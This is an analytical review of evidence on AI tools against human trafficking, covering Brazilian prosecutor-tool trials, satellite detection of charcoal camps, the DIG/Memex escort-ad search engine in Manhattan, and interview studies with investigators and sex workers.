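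National figures are only weak evidence of whether the tool increased rescues. *Urban activity accounted for most slave labor in Brazil last year* (Sinimbú, 2026) reports, from labour ministry data, that Brazilian authorities rescued 2,772 people from conditions analogous to slavery in 2025. At the historical average of 6.9 rescues per task force, 460 task forces would rescue about 3,170 people. If the treated offices had reached 11.9 while the controls stayed at 6.9, the total would have been about 4,270. There is no sign of a national surge, but the ministry's figure covers a slightly different period, and the actual number of task forces is unknown. The figure also combines treated and control offices, so the tool might have helped while rescues fell generally.

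### Penalties in the second trial

The second trial follows cases beyond the inspection. The Stanford Human Trafficking Data Lab explains that Brazil pursues most labour trafficking in civil court, partly because it can't prosecute companies criminally. The trial's main outcome is the total value of civil penalties, including fines, damages, restitution to workers and seized assets, in each case where investigators found trafficking.

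The total also includes money that employers may never pay. A settlement can require an employer to do something, and Babiarz and colleagues value that obligation at the fine for breaking it. If a farm owner agrees to build proper dormitories or pay R$50,000, the agreement adds R$50,000 to the total even if he builds them and pays nothing. A drafting tool that inserts standard clauses could therefore raise the recorded penalties just by adding obligations. Some of those obligations might protect workers, but an agency would want to know how much of any increase was money workers received.

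The tool may also change which cases enter the average. Babiarz and colleagues treat the flow of cases as independent of the experiment because the tool is used only after a tip has become a case. That is reasonable for cases opened, but the main outcome covers only cases in which investigators found trafficking, and the tool is supposed to help them find it. For example, a control office might find ten cases with average penalties of R$26,000, or R$260,000 in total. If a treated office finds ten similar cases and, because of the tool, five smaller ones worth R$10,000 each, its total is higher, at R$310,000, but its average is lower, at about R$20,700. It would therefore look worse on the main outcome despite finding more trafficking.

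The secondary outcome, the share of all opened cases that lead to some form of prosecution, avoids much of this problem. Prosecution here includes a settlement or a place on the Dirty List, which cuts employers off from credit at public banks. Historically, about 45 of the 136 cases in each jurisdiction per year reached this stage. Innovations for Poverty Action instead describes this outcome as the number of cases that go to formal investigation. The two measures could diverge, since an office might open many more investigations without filing more lawsuits.

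No one had compiled complete data on penalties before, so Babiarz and colleagues had to estimate the trial's power from the fines that authorities impose at the time of a rescue, which average R$26,086. They calculated that the trial could detect a 26.7% increase in these fines. This appears to assume about 1,470 cases, the number that 45 prosecutions a year in each jurisdiction would produce over the trial's 17 months. With 700 cases, the minimum in the registration, the smallest detectable increase would be closer to a third.

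Babiarz and colleagues submitted the second trial's registration late, on 8 June 2026, more than three months after the listed end of the intervention. Researchers register trials in advance so that they can't choose the most flattering outcome after seeing the data. They may not have seen the main outcome when they registered, since they still had to compile the data. But the first trial covered the same jurisdictions and its intervention had ended the previous September, so they could already have known which group was rescuing more people. The registration still limits what they can do in the analysis, but it offers less protection than the first trial's, which came a month before that trial's intervention began. They also specified a main analysis at the level of task forces, as in the first trial, although they defined the outcome for individual cases.

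The treated offices can't have used the same software throughout, either. In the first registration, a locally run open-source model writes the summaries, while in the second, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 do. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, six months after the listed start, so the results will be an average over several versions. They also won't separate the value of the drafting features from that of the scores and map, because the same offices have both.

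### Results without reasons

Neither trial's registered outcomes measure how prosecutors reason. If treated offices rescue more people, their prosecutors may have weighed the score sensibly against the rest of the file, followed it without much thought and benefited because it was usually right, or ignored it and used only the map.

The difference would matter as soon as the model became less reliable, which could happen if cases shifted from rural to urban areas. That shift may already be under way in Brazil. According to Sinimbú, 68% of the workers rescued in 2025 were in urban areas, the first year they outnumbered rural workers. A model trained mainly on rural inspections might score tips about building sites badly, and prosecutors who had stopped questioning its scores would be slow to notice.

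A randomised trial of a risk score with American judges could compare decisions in individual cases with and without the score. The Brazilian researchers could make a similar but more limited comparison by running the model on control offices' tips without showing anyone the scores. If control prosecutors inspected 60% of the highest-scoring tips and treated prosecutors inspected 75%, the tool would have raised the inspection rate for those tips by about 15 percentage points. Comparing the lowest-scoring tips in the same way would show which cases treated prosecutors had stopped pursuing.

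Those dropped cases matter because large rescues improve the trial's main outcome. Babiarz expects that the tool may steer prosecutors towards sites with more victims. An office could then improve its average by neglecting tips about a single domestic worker, and this would count as a success in the trial.

Interviews would help explain prosecutors' choices. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Evidence for Impact* (2025) recommends combining randomised trials with qualitative research for this reason, and most of the trafficking studies the charity funds do so. Prosecutors could describe a recent case in which they disagreed with the score, and researchers could compare their accounts with what was in the file at the time.

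### Finding charcoal camps by satellite

Before the lab built its satellite tool, authorities relied on tips to find charcoal camps. Pinpointing a camp could take days, and by then the traffickers might have moved the workers. According to Stanford Health Policy, the tool identified 21 likely sites in one early round, and government staff investigated them further before a task force went to inspect them.

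The tool locates charcoal production, which often involves forced labour in this region. It can't detect whether the workers are in debt to the owner or free to leave, so inspectors still have to find that out on site. Its accuracy at finding kilns therefore doesn't measure how often those kilns involve trafficking.

The figures for tenfold increases in raids and rescues come from Stanford Impact Labs' *A Solution Big Enough*, an article that draws on a talk Babiarz gave at a storytelling event. The article cites no paper, and Stanford University republished it without adding one. In April 2026 the Stanford Human Trafficking Data Lab's publications page showed only "Coming soon", though the lab had already published a survey of farm workers.

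The size of the gain is hard to judge without a paper. A tenfold increase could mean 50 rescued workers instead of 5, or 500 instead of 50. The article does not define the "typical years" used for comparison. It also omits how many of the 130 inspected sites were ones where inspectors found forced labour, which would show how often a detected kiln led to a trafficking case.

The Stanford Human Trafficking Data Lab plans a stronger test, which it describes in *Using AI to Detect Human Trafficking from Space in the Brazilian Amazon*. This quasi-experimental study will compare groups without assigning them at random, and will measure the probability that authorities inspect a known kiln, the number of kilns inspected per task force and the number of workers rescued from charcoal sites.

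The first measure can mislead because the tool adds to the number of known kilns. If authorities used to know of 10 kilns and inspected 8, and now know of 200 and inspect 130, the probability of inspection has fallen from 80% to 65% even though they inspect far more kilns. The lab could avoid this by running the algorithm on old satellite images to count kilns the same way before and after the launch. It could also compare charcoal raids in Maranhão, the north-eastern state where it piloted the tool, with raids in states that did not yet have it. That comparison will become harder as the lab extends the tool to every charcoal-producing region in Brazil.

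The satellite work could also affect the results of the first Bússola I.A. trial. If Maranhão is one of the 23 jurisdictions and some of the extra charcoal raids took place during the trial, those raids would raise or lower the tool's apparent effect, depending on whether Maranhão was in the treated or the control group. The public registration does not list the jurisdictions in each group. The researchers could check for this problem by repeating the analysis without the charcoal raids.

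## Before-and-after reports from American agencies

American police and prosecutors have used AI to search escort advertisements for about a decade, but nobody chose at random which agencies got the tools. The evidence consists mainly of figures from before and after an agency adopted a tool, and counts that developers publish. The best-documented tool is Domain-specific Insight Graphs (DIG), a search engine from the University of Southern California (USC). The US defence research agency DARPA paid for it through Memex, a programme that produced a set of search tools. Prosecutors often call the tools themselves Memex.

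### How DIG works

Kejriwal, one of the system's developers, describes the system and its use in *A Deployed Investigative AI Search Engine for Combating Human Trafficking at Web Scale* (2026).

DIG finds relevant web pages using known web addresses and words such as "escort" and "incall", then extracts facts from each page. Phone numbers and email addresses follow predictable patterns, so simple rules usually find them. Ethnicity, hair colour and street addresses are harder to extract, so DIG uses word lists and statistical models for those. It checks place names against Geonames, a public database. The deployed version held over two billion extracted facts.

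The software also groups advertisements that share contact details. If one advertisement shares a phone number with a second, and the second shares an email address with a third, the software can put all three in the same group. The developers infer that such a group is probably a "vendor", meaning several escorts under one organiser, but Kjellgren pointed out that independent escorts may share a marketing agency.

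An investigator who enters a phone number sees the advertisements that carried it, when and where they appeared, and which other numbers appeared with it. Every fact links to a stored copy of the original page, even if the advertiser has since deleted the original. The investigator can therefore see if DIG has misread a price as part of a phone number. Kejriwal reports that users wanted these copies and preferred to check them before acting, but gives no figures on how often they checked.

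DARPA tested DIG against competing systems in 2016. Three teams answered 40 investigative questions, first from 1.3 million web pages and then from about 4,000 that experts had labelled. The organisers scored the results from 0 to 1, with more credit for correct answers near the top of the list. DIG averaged over 0.6 on questions about single facts and between 0.5 and 0.6 on questions about linked advertisements. Under the usual formula, a search with only one correct answer scores 0.63 if that answer comes second and everything else on the list is wrong, so DIG's score on single facts doesn't support Kejriwal's conclusion that investigators could use most of what it returned. The test also didn't have investigators make decisions with the results.

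Starting in 2018, the Manhattan District Attorney's Human Trafficking Response Unit distributed DIG for free. Kejriwal says more than 200 agencies used it, whereas the IEEE Computer Society says over 200 law enforcement "officials" did. Neither number measures how much they used it, since an agency could have many regular users or one officer who rarely logged in.

### The New York figures

The main evidence that DIG changed what agencies do comes from New York. Kejriwal writes that arrests of sex workers fell substantially there, while the share of cases later investigated as trafficking rose from less than 1% to more than 60%. Kejriwal's abstract on the institute's website gives the same percentages for "trafficking-related arrests", which is a different measure because many investigations end without an arrest. Neither version gives the years or the number of cases.

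The closest match is in an undated article by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which also worked on Memex. It reports that the share of prostitution arrests the Manhattan unit screened for signs of trafficking rose from 5% to 62% when Memex was introduced. If this is where "more than 60%" comes from, the figure measures how often prosecutors looked for trafficking, not how often they found it. The match is inexact, since the starting point differs and the article names another Memex tool, TellFinder, but not DIG.

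In testimony to Congress, Vance (2018), then Manhattan's district attorney, gave figures for 2017 alone.

| Source | What it counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kejriwal, paper | Share of cases later investigated as trafficking | Under 1% | Over 60% |
| Kejriwal, abstract | "Trafficking-related arrests" | Under 1% | Over 60% |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory | Share of prostitution arrests screened for signs of trafficking | 5% | 62% |
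| MIT Lincoln Laboratory | Investigations of prostitution-related arrests per year | 15 | 300 |
| Vance | Arrests screened with Memex tools | Not given | Over 6,000 |
| Vance | Trafficking investigations that used Memex | Not given | 271 |
| Vance | New sex trafficking indictments that used Memex | Not given | 6 |

Even if all 271 investigations began with a screened arrest, there was only one for every 22 arrests screened, and one indictment for every 1,000. Most of the 6,000 people screened were probably not under arrest for prostitution. The whole city had only 2,682 prostitution-related arrests in 2014, according to the Urban Justice Center's *There used to be tens of thousands of prostitution arrests annually* (2023). Manhattan had 326 the following year, according to court data cited in a records request by Grant (2017), *Prosecution of prostitution-related offenses, 2015*.

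Indictments don't seem to have risen along with investigations. Sotera, a Memex contractor, quoted Vance in 2015 as saying that the office was using the tools in 20 open investigations and had eight open indictments. In 2017 there were only six new indictments. Cases open at one moment aren't strictly comparable with new cases over a year, but a large rise in indictments would be hard to reconcile with the 2017 figure.

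More screening may well have been worthwhile, because courts had often punished trafficking survivors for offences that resulted from their own exploitation. The Urban Institute describes a group of New York lawyers who used state law to clear 1,255 such convictions from survivors' records.

### What else changed in Manhattan

Manhattan prosecutors had begun to change their approach before Memex existed. *Prosecutors focus on pimps and clients instead of women* (2012), a news report reproduced by Prostitution Research & Education, quotes Vance describing women in prostitution as people "who need help". It also covers the arraignment of 14 men on charges of patronising a prostitute. New York then opened Human Trafficking Intervention Courts, which Courthouse News described as a way to get defendants treatment and help them escape exploitation.

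Vance created the Human Trafficking Response Unit in 2014, the year Memex began. The unit's staff included a social worker, a forensic accountant and a data engineer, any of whom might have increased the number of trafficking investigations. The office was also using intelligence about the people and places behind crime to guide its prosecutions more generally, a programme the Center for Court Innovation (2017) studied.

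The police also changed their priorities. Kapp (2017), in *NYPD Has Rescued More Sex Trafficking Victims This Year*, reported that a senior officer had told an audience that the department was now focusing on buyers and on those who force others into prostitution. According to the Urban Justice Center, the department dates its biggest change in priorities to 2017. Such a policy should reduce arrests of sex workers with or without new software.

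A drop in arrests can also raise the trafficking share, even when police find no additional trafficking. Suppose police make 1,000 prostitution-related arrests in a year, and nine lead to trafficking investigations. The share is 0.9%. If police then stop arresting most people who sell sex, and total arrests fall to 14 while trafficking investigations stay at nine, the share rises to 64%.

Totals did eventually fall that low. The Manhattan district attorney's office stopped prosecuting prostitution and unlicensed massage in April 2021 (The Washington Times, 2021), and it declined to prosecute all 12 prostitution arrests made in 2022, according to Documented's *Despite Reforms, Sex Workers in New York Still Live in Fear of Arrest* (2023). A comparison that includes those years would mostly measure the change in policy.

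The software may still have made the new policy practical, since screening 6,000 arrests by hand might have been impossible. Jennifer Dolle, the unit's deputy chief, told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that her staff used the tools every day and that investigations had taken considerably longer before the office had them. But the office adopted the tools, specialist staff and new priorities within a few years of each other, so a single before-and-after figure can't show how much each contributed.

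Comparing Manhattan with other boroughs would have helped, because they share its police force but have their own district attorneys. The national distribution of DIG offered a better opportunity, because the developers could have chosen at random which of the 200 agencies due to receive the software got it first, much as the Brazilian researchers did with their jurisdictions.

### Finding leads and checking them

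DIG's developers expected risk scores and automatically generated leads to be central features. Practitioners told the team that they already had plenty of leads and that the hard part was investigating and corroborating them. Kejriwal reports that the team changed its priorities in response.

This distinction matters when an agency is choosing which tool to buy. Suppose a unit can check 20 leads a month and has 100 waiting. A tool that adds 50 more leads helps only if some of them are better than those already in the queue and the unit can tell which. A tool that halves the checking time lets the unit check 40 leads a month and drop the bad ones sooner.

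Checking is also easier for the software. It starts from a tip, an arrest or a phone number that someone already has reason to suspect, so trafficking is more common among these cases than among advertisements in general. But errors affect individuals more directly. A wrong link during an open investigation can make a particular woman look like part of a trafficking ring, and an advertisement that DIG failed to collect can make a true account look uncorroborated.

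Kejriwal doesn't report how many practitioners gave this advice or where they worked. A specialist unit in a large city may have more tips than it can handle, while a child protection agency may not know which missing teenagers are being advertised online. There is evidently still some demand for tools that find possible cases. The Manhattan unit used Memex for mass screening, and the American company Marinus Analytics has introduced STAR, a tool that ranks networks of advertisements by risk, in Britain.

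Kejriwal acknowledges that usefulness in live investigations is much harder to measure than performance in a test. Investigators rarely learn the full truth about a case, and they may value a result that is partly wrong. For example, a search for one woman might return another woman's advertisement with a photograph of the same hotel room. That result would count as an error in a benchmark, but the investigator might use it to work out where to go.

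Agencies could still learn something from a sample of leads if investigators recorded, for each one, what they believed before searching, what the tool returned and what they did next. Months later, a colleague could compare those notes with any evidence found since. This would at least show how often a search changed the direction of a case, and whether that evidence supported the change.

### Claims about time saved

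Developers often describe the benefit of these tools as time saved. Marinus Analytics' main product, Traffic Jam, searches and links escort advertisements much as DIG does. In *The Role of Technology in Countering Trafficking in Persons*, the company's co-founder, Kennedy (2020), told Congress that Traffic Jam often reduces investigative time "from months to days". Gruet's *AI System Built at USC Helps Investigators Track Down and Convict Sex Traffickers* quotes Kejriwal as saying that DIG does in seconds what might take a detective weeks. *How Artificial Intelligence Is Tracking Sex Traffickers*, an article on the website of the software vendor ThirdEye Data, says that AI made one unnamed prosecutor's investigations 50 to 60% faster. None of these sources describes how the time was measured.

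Kejriwal's comparison concerns one task, linking names and phone numbers across advertisements. According to Daggett's *Prepared Testimony for the Congressional Hearing on The Role of Technology* (2020), a whole trafficking case often takes more than a year. If the linking takes three weeks of a year-long case, doing it in seconds shortens the case by less than 6%. Investigators may not control much of the remaining time. Vance complained that some companies, including GoDaddy and T-Mobile, took as long as six months to hand over records.

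The time saved could still be valuable, because an analyst who saves three weeks on one case can work on another while waiting for phone records for the first. To show this, an agency would have to count completed cases per analyst and compare that figure with the figure at similar agencies that lacked the tool.

### Counts of victims

Kennedy also told Congress that Traffic Jam had helped identify an estimated 6,800 sex trafficking victims in two years, but did not explain who made the estimate or what "helped identify" means. The figure could include both a girl whom police found only because of the software and a woman already in a shelter whose old advertisements an officer looked up afterwards. The same uncertainty affects any count of children identified with Spotlight, an advertisement-search tool that the American charity Thorn developed for police. The useful number for either tool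 is how many victims police would have missed, or found much later, without it.

A more recent claim is easier to examine because it has a clear denominator. The company's chief executive, Jones (2025), testified in *Using Modern Tools to Counter Human Trafficking* that the company had compared 60,000 missing-person records with online advertisements over two years and located 734 victims aged 13 to 25. Such a match could be very important. One 15-year-old had appeared in advertisements for months, including late in a pregnancy, without public safety agencies noticing.

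Jones doesn't say how the company confirmed the matches. If the software wrongly matched one record in 200, it would produce about 300 false matches. Staff may have removed such errors by hand, but the testimony gives no error rate. It also combines children with adults, and an advertisement alone doesn't establish force, fraud or coercion in an adult's case.

Finally, Jones doesn't report how many of the 734 people the police later found, or how many they had already found. Marinus Analytics could find out both by asking agencies about a sample of the alerts they received. To estimate what the alerts add, it could also check how soon police find missing people where no agency receives alerts.

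Official statistics can't fill these gaps. At a 2020 U.S. House hearing, Matthew Daggett of MIT Lincoln Laboratory said agencies count prosecutions and victims served but have no measure of how well the government's response works as a whole. He recommended developing such measures alongside new technology.

### Old advertisements as evidence in court

The most convincing examples of these tools making a difference come from individual prosecutions. Kejriwal told Gruet that prosecutors needed to see what a trafficker had posted six months or a year earlier, as well as what was online that day. In one case, a defendant argued that the victim had taken part willingly. Investigators used DIG's archive to show that he had posted advertisements of her while she was unconscious in hospital.

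Archived advertisements can also help investigators find more victims. USC Viterbi's *Breaking the Cycle of Victimization* reports that after the arrest of Froilan Rosado, a Manhattan trafficker, investigators searched his advertisements with TellFinder and an early version of DIG, and found more girls through the contact details and photographs. In 2015 he was sentenced to 7 to 14 years. Jones argues that such records also ease the burden on victims, especially children, because the case depends less on their testimony.

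An archived advertisement can show that someone offered a person for sex on a certain date, but usually not who wrote it or whether the person advertised had agreed. The archive might also help the defence, for instance if it contains advertisements that a woman posted before she met the defendant.

It is also unclear how many convictions depended on the tools. USC Viterbi cites a DARPA manager's count of 18 felony sex trafficking convictions that Memex software had helped secure. Kejriwal's later paper claims at least six documented prosecutions over a decade, perhaps because it uses a stricter standard. Someone would have to read the case files to judge whether the other evidence would have been enough to convict. It might not have been enough in the hospital case, where the dated advertisements were direct evidence against the defendant's claim of consent.

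## Interviews and focus groups with investigators, tool builders and sex workers

A few researchers have asked investigators why they followed one lead and dropped another, which counts of arrests and convictions can't show. They have also interviewed tool builders and sex workers. These studies are the best source on how people think about the tools, but they all rely on what people said. None of the researchers watched investigators use a tool on live cases or compared their decisions with and without one.

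### Focus groups on a British indicator matrix

The study closest to measuring a change in judgement is about a tool that does not use AI, the Sexual Trafficking Identification Matrix (STIM). STIM is a structured list of indicators for assessing profiles on adult service websites, where sex workers advertise. Officers compare a profile with the list to judge how likely it is that a trafficker runs it and how urgently police should act. They make every judgement themselves, but STIM raises much the same question as a classifier because both are used to turn features of an advertisement into an estimate of risk.

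*Embedding critical reflective practice in policing* (L’Hoiry, Moretti and Antonopoulos, 2024) reports on seven interviews and 16 focus groups with STIM users from nine police forces in England and Wales and one intelligence unit that serves every force in the UK. Each focus group had four to eight participants, all of whom had used STIM for at least six months. When a team could not meet, one member gave an interview on its behalf. The researchers returned to each organisation every 6 to 12 months, so some officers took part several times.

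They give five examples of how officers' understanding had changed:

| Feature | Why it might suggest trafficking | What officers told the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Movement between cities | Traffickers often move their victims | Sex workers also tour, and some rent rooms to keep clients away from home |
| "She" or "they" in the text | Someone else may control the person | A colleague may organise bookings or help with the language |
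| A very long list of sexual services | The person may be unable to refuse | The person may need money or want more enquiries, or the website may tick every box by default |
| Emojis | Researchers have linked some, such as crowns and cherries, to traffickers | Most mean little, but a leaf or snowflake may advertise drugs |
| Clients' reviews on other websites | Clients may describe signs of control | Reviews can mention bruises or a man at the address, but the matrix had no place to record them |

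Officers had become more cautious about movement, third-party wording and long lists of services, but they wanted more signals to look for in emojis and reviews. A snowflake emoji may mean someone is selling cocaine, but it does not show that anyone is being forced to sell sex.

One officer considered a profile more suspicious if it showed someone spending two weeks at a time in ten different places than if it showed someone based in a single city with an occasional week elsewhere. This finer distinction about movement may not help officers find victims any better than a cruder rule would. In Lugo-Graulich's American sample, references to touring several places were less typical of advertisements from trafficking cases than of the other advertisements. That study counted phrases in advertisements and did not follow profiles over time, so its finding and the officer's observation could both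 be right.

L'Hoiry and colleagues credit the matrix and the feedback sessions with prompting officers to question their assumptions, but the officers' comments suggest that other sources contributed too. The officer who knew about the default ticks had heard about them from sex workers during the force's partnership work. Another had learned from clients' reviews that services listed as free often cost extra. The researchers did not report what officers believed before they began using the STIM, and they had no comparison group of officers who investigated the same websites without it. An officer who reads profiles for two years may well discover that sex workers go on tour, even without the STIM.

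The researchers also ran the sessions about their own tool, the STIM, and every user had to take part, so officers may have been reluctant to call it a waste of time, or keen to sound thoughtful. They criticised particular indicators quite freely, which counts against the idea that they were simply being polite. But L'Hoiry and colleagues say they were not assessing the STIM's accuracy, so the sessions cannot show whether its users found more victims or troubled fewer sex workers.

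### The dispute with SWARM

SWARM, a collective that campaigns for the rights of people who sell sexual services, argues that the STIM's indicators rest on inaccurate assumptions about sex work, and that tools of this kind harm sex workers by giving police more power over them. L'Hoiry and colleagues acknowledge the criticism and reply that officers' critical reflection reduces these risks.

The focus groups partly support SWARM on the assumptions. The original matrix included indicators on movement and third-party involvement, and officers who used it came to doubt both. L'Hoiry and colleagues also concede that sex workers' collectives had long known some of what police were now learning. They describe the matrix as the joint work of police, non-governmental organisations and academics. Consulting sex workers' collectives at the outset might have exposed the weak indicators before officers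 used them to assess anyone.

The reply is less convincing on police power. An officer can read profiles more thoughtfully and still visit as many addresses as before. Using clients' reviews would also give police more information about people nobody has accused of anything. To answer SWARM on this point, the researchers would need to know how many sex workers police visited who turned out not to be trafficking victims, before and after a force adopted the matrix.

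A written list still has some merit, because without the STIM police would probably search these websites anyway, using rules of thumb that nobody outside the force could see or correct. But the STIM's developers keep the current version confidential for operational reasons, so outsiders cannot fully inspect it either.

### How American investigators describe their work

Deeb-Swihart's doctoral dissertation, *Human-Centered Approach To Technology To Combat Human Trafficking* (2022), covers the whole investigation, whereas the STIM sessions concerned one tool. The dissertation combines interviews with investigators, a review of computing research and the design of a new tool.

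The 16 interviewees were detectives, analysts and other law enforcement staff, some retired. One was Canadian and the rest worked in the United States. All had at least a year's experience with trafficking cases. Georgia Tech's *Combating Human Trafficking Through Technology* calls the resulting 2019 conference paper the first study of technology's role in trafficking investigations. The interviews predate the language models that now write summaries and draft documents for prosecutors.

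Nine of the 16 investigators worked only on cases that began with a tip or a referral. The other seven also looked for victims themselves, typically by searching sex-work advertisements. Much of the software made specifically for trafficking cases supports that kind of search, so few of the nine investigators' cases would have begun with it. Several of the nine did use it later in a case, to identify a victim or trace where she had been.

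Investigators used many programs at once for that later work. To identify one person, one investigator often had Spotlight, Traffic Jam, an undercover Facebook account and one or more advertising sites open together. The investigator said that after moving a few tabs along, "I'll have no clue what I just looked at." Colleagues kept track of cases with sticky notes, spreadsheets and memory. Some had software that charted links between people and phone numbers, but found it too cumbersome for routine cases.

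In this account, the risk is that an investigator loses a connection between two results, rather than trusting one result too much. Most participants who used two commercial search tools, Accurint and Kaseware, said they had to check results against other sources because the underlying databases were often inaccurate. As they described it, this is the opposite of automation bias. However, an outdated address is fairly easy to recognise, because the person turns out not to live there, while an investigator has no similarly quick way to tell that a risk score is too low. People may also remember the times they checked a result more easily than the times they didn't.

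The interviewees did not treat a search result as proof of trafficking. One said that learning a victim's whole story often took three or four conversations, and that the victim might disappear between them. A tool can help an investigator find the victim again, but the investigator's conclusions still depend heavily on those conversations.

Deeb-Swihart reports that all the officers said they had no interest in arresting adults who sell sex voluntarily. They may well be sincere, but arrest records from their units would be better evidence of what happens. The officers were also specialists, mostly from larger departments with more technology than average, and many investigators in such units had chosen the work. A patrol officer shown the same advertisement might respond quite differently.

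### From investigators' requests to a prototype

Investigators mostly asked for better ways to share and organise information. Victims often move between jurisdictions, so two departments can work on the same case without knowing it. One officer who needed a contact in Las Vegas stood up in the squad room and shouted, "Anyone know someone in Vegas?" Others wanted tools that worked together, or a way to map where and when a person had appeared in advertisements.

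Deeb-Swihart opposes granting the request for a unified national database until researchers find ways to protect people's rights, and takes a similar view of facial recognition, which some interviewees wanted. A national database would inevitably hold information about voluntary sex workers, and police officers have misused an existing national crime database to stalk former partners. The current separate systems happen to protect privacy because they make information harder to find. Interviews with users are a good way to learn what they want, but granting it may harm other people.

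The prototype provides the requested maps. An investigator enters a phone number, and the software finds other numbers whose advertisements appeared in similar places and, optionally, on similar dates. It gives each match a similarity score, and the investigator can compare the two routes and read the advertisements. The score measures overlap in movement, not the likelihood of trafficking.

COVID restrictions prevented Deeb-Swihart from testing the prototype with investigators. Instead, another researcher played the investigator in two informal trials with real advertisements. In the first, the 50 closest matches scored only about 14% to 24%, which initially suggested that none of them was connected to the original number. But when the testers read the advertisements, they found that one number, with a score of about 16%, had used identical text. In the second trial, the testers cut 50 matches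 down to four in less than ten minutes. The most likely link scored just 13%, but its advertisements named the same organisation as the original.

Anyone who relied on the scores would probably have dismissed both links. The testers found them because the software let them see the advertisements behind each score. This is a useful warning about tools that display a score and hide the source material. However, it comes from only two cases, and the person playing the investigator had no backlog of other work. Nobody confirmed the links, and in the first trial the matching number might have belonged to a spammer who copied other people's advertisements.

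An investigator can require two routes to match in date, only in order, or in neither. Deeb-Swihart also found that this setting greatly changed which phone numbers appeared in the results. Two investigators who started with the same phone number but chose different settings could therefore reach different conclusions without disagreeing about any of the evidence.

### Whom developers consult

Few developers seem to have spoken to investigators at this length. Deeb-Swihart also reviewed 69 computing papers on trafficking published between 2001 and 2020. About 73% named law enforcement as an intended user, but very few mentioned involving police in the design. Only 11 discussed ethics explicitly, and two took account of survivors' needs. Three were mainly about labour trafficking. The review left out commercial tools that nobody had described in an academic paper, so companies' practices may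 have been better or worse.

In most of the papers, experts on trafficking only labelled the training data. Developers rarely asked them to evaluate the finished system's results. Deeb-Swihart warns that people meant to act as a safeguard on a system may instead change their own behaviour because of it, and calls for studies of real use to find out whether they do. The papers offered little evidence to support a developer's assumption that officers will catch a system's mistakes.

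Nair and colleagues set out to detect trafficking in escort advertisements. After talking to survivors and survivor-led organisations, they decided to build a tool that helps survivors preserve and manage evidence instead. They also set up an advisory board that includes survivors, reduced automation and put more emphasis on consent. They say the obstacles were ethical, not technical, including false positives and excessive surveillance.

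This is a rare example of developers explaining why they abandoned a tool. The account is their own, and they do not report how many survivors they spoke to or whether the new tool has helped anyone. A police force might object that a survivor has to be free, or at least able to use the tool safely, before she can document anything, while a search of advertisements might reach someone still under a trafficker's control. The two tools serve people at different stages, so evidence that one works would not settle whether the other should exist.

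### What investigative and protective staff notice

Do-Ngoc and Carmel carried out the most recent interviews in this group, 14 of them between October 2025 and February 2026. The interviewees often used the same words, such as "privacy" and "harm", but worried about different things.

People in investigative work worried most about undetected exploitation. One interviewee with law enforcement experience looked for patterns across visa, travel, address and financial records. When the researchers asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, the interviewee replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry". Another, who investigates the dark web, called protecting data at all costs "kind of a hindrance to the cause" and argued that exploitation, particularly of children, was serious enough to justify collecting and combining a great deal of data.

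People who worked on protection saw the same kinds of data as a possible danger to victims. One charity designed its advice chatbot knowing that an abuser might be watching the user's screen. The chatbot requires no account, doesn't record IP addresses, and has a quick-exit button. Frontline staff wanted photographs in the screening tool that asks workers whether they want help to leave, so that they could tell apart workers with similar names. The developers left photographs out because of the risk of harm. A researcher who handles records of assisted victims at an international organisation said, "we don't share that information with law enforcement".

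These choices affect investigators' later decisions, often without the investigators knowing it. If a screening tool stores no photographs, nobody can use its records to look up a photograph of a missing worker or of one who has fled an employer and is being tracked down. An evaluation that looked only at what officers did with the available information would miss both effects.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel attribute much of the difference to people's professional settings and experience. That is plausible, but only about four of the 14 interviewees worked on investigative tools, and one of them, a researcher who builds tools for police and border agencies, did not fit the pattern. This researcher accepted limits on identifying individuals as "completely justified for human rights", even though the limits reduced what investigators could do. With so few people, it is hard to separate the influence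 of a profession from individual opinion. Do-Ngoc and Carmel found many of the interviewees through their own contacts or other interviewees, and they present the results as a way to develop theory, not as a survey of the field.

The developer left ethics to the user, and the dark-web investigator left the final judgement to the courts, but users and courts may be unable to catch mistakes. An officer who doesn't know what labels the training data used can't question them, and a court never hears about a tip that a tool ranked too low.

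The same developer, however, also talked about wanting to stay involved long enough to "see whether it will do good or harm", and regretted not having found a customer who would keep the tools going. Some people may pass on responsibility partly because their contract or funding ends before anyone uses the product. Another participant, from the worker-screening team, credited that team's fieldwork and repeated redesigns to the "luxury of time" at a research institute.

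### What sex workers and advocates expect

None of the 14 took part as a survivor or a worker, and the STIM sessions did not include sex workers. For *Policing sex work online*, a Canadian master's thesis, Brown (2024) interviewed 21 people (sex workers, academics and members of sex workers' rights organisations) about proposals to have AI search advertisements for signs of trafficking. According to Brown, more than 50 organisations, universities and companies have said they are creating such systems.

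The interviews covered the signals these systems would use, including suspicious wording, several names in one advertisement, changes of contact details and payment in cryptocurrency. Participants feared that the systems would continue a long history of harm from anti-trafficking campaigns, especially to migrant, transgender and racialised sex workers. Brown concludes that developers should be cautious about building such systems without sex workers' input and sound knowledge of the industry.

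The participants' concerns are mostly predictions about possible systems rather than reports from people a particular tool had flagged. The sample also included campaigners, who are likely to be more critical than sex workers in general. But the concerns have some basis in experience. Brown cites earlier research that linked lost income and worse working conditions to closer police attention to advertising websites.

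Such fears could also affect the tools' results. Nair and colleagues describe a "chilling effect" in which sex workers who fear criminal charges censor their own advertisements. Some might also disguise their phone numbers to avoid automated searches. A disguised number was the strongest indicator of trafficking in Lugo-Graulich's data, so doing so could make them look more suspicious. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but developers could check whether the wording of advertisements changes after police publicise a new tool.

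The American officers' assurances and the Canadian participants' fears may be compatible. The officers were trafficking specialists talking about whom they wanted to arrest, but as Kjellgren warned, even a welfare check can frighten sex workers and disrupt their business.

### Checking what officers say

Interviews can uncover reasons that would be very hard to find in case data. For example, an officer who has heard from a sex worker that a website ticks the boxes for services automatically can explain why many profiles list so many. Someone could analyse thousands of profiles and find that long lists are common without realising this. Interviews can also show why people stop using a tool, as with the link charts that took too long to draw.

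Interviews and focus groups are much weaker evidence that decisions have changed or improved. Suppose officers used to visit the people behind all 100 profiles that showed frequent movement, and 10 of those people were trafficking victims. After learning about touring, the officers visit only 40. If those 40 include nine of the victims, the officers have spared 59 people who were not victims a visit and missed one victim. If they include only four victims, the average result of picking 40 at random, the officers have spared 54 people who were not victims but missed six victims. In both cases, the officers could truthfully tell a researcher that they had become more careful about movement.

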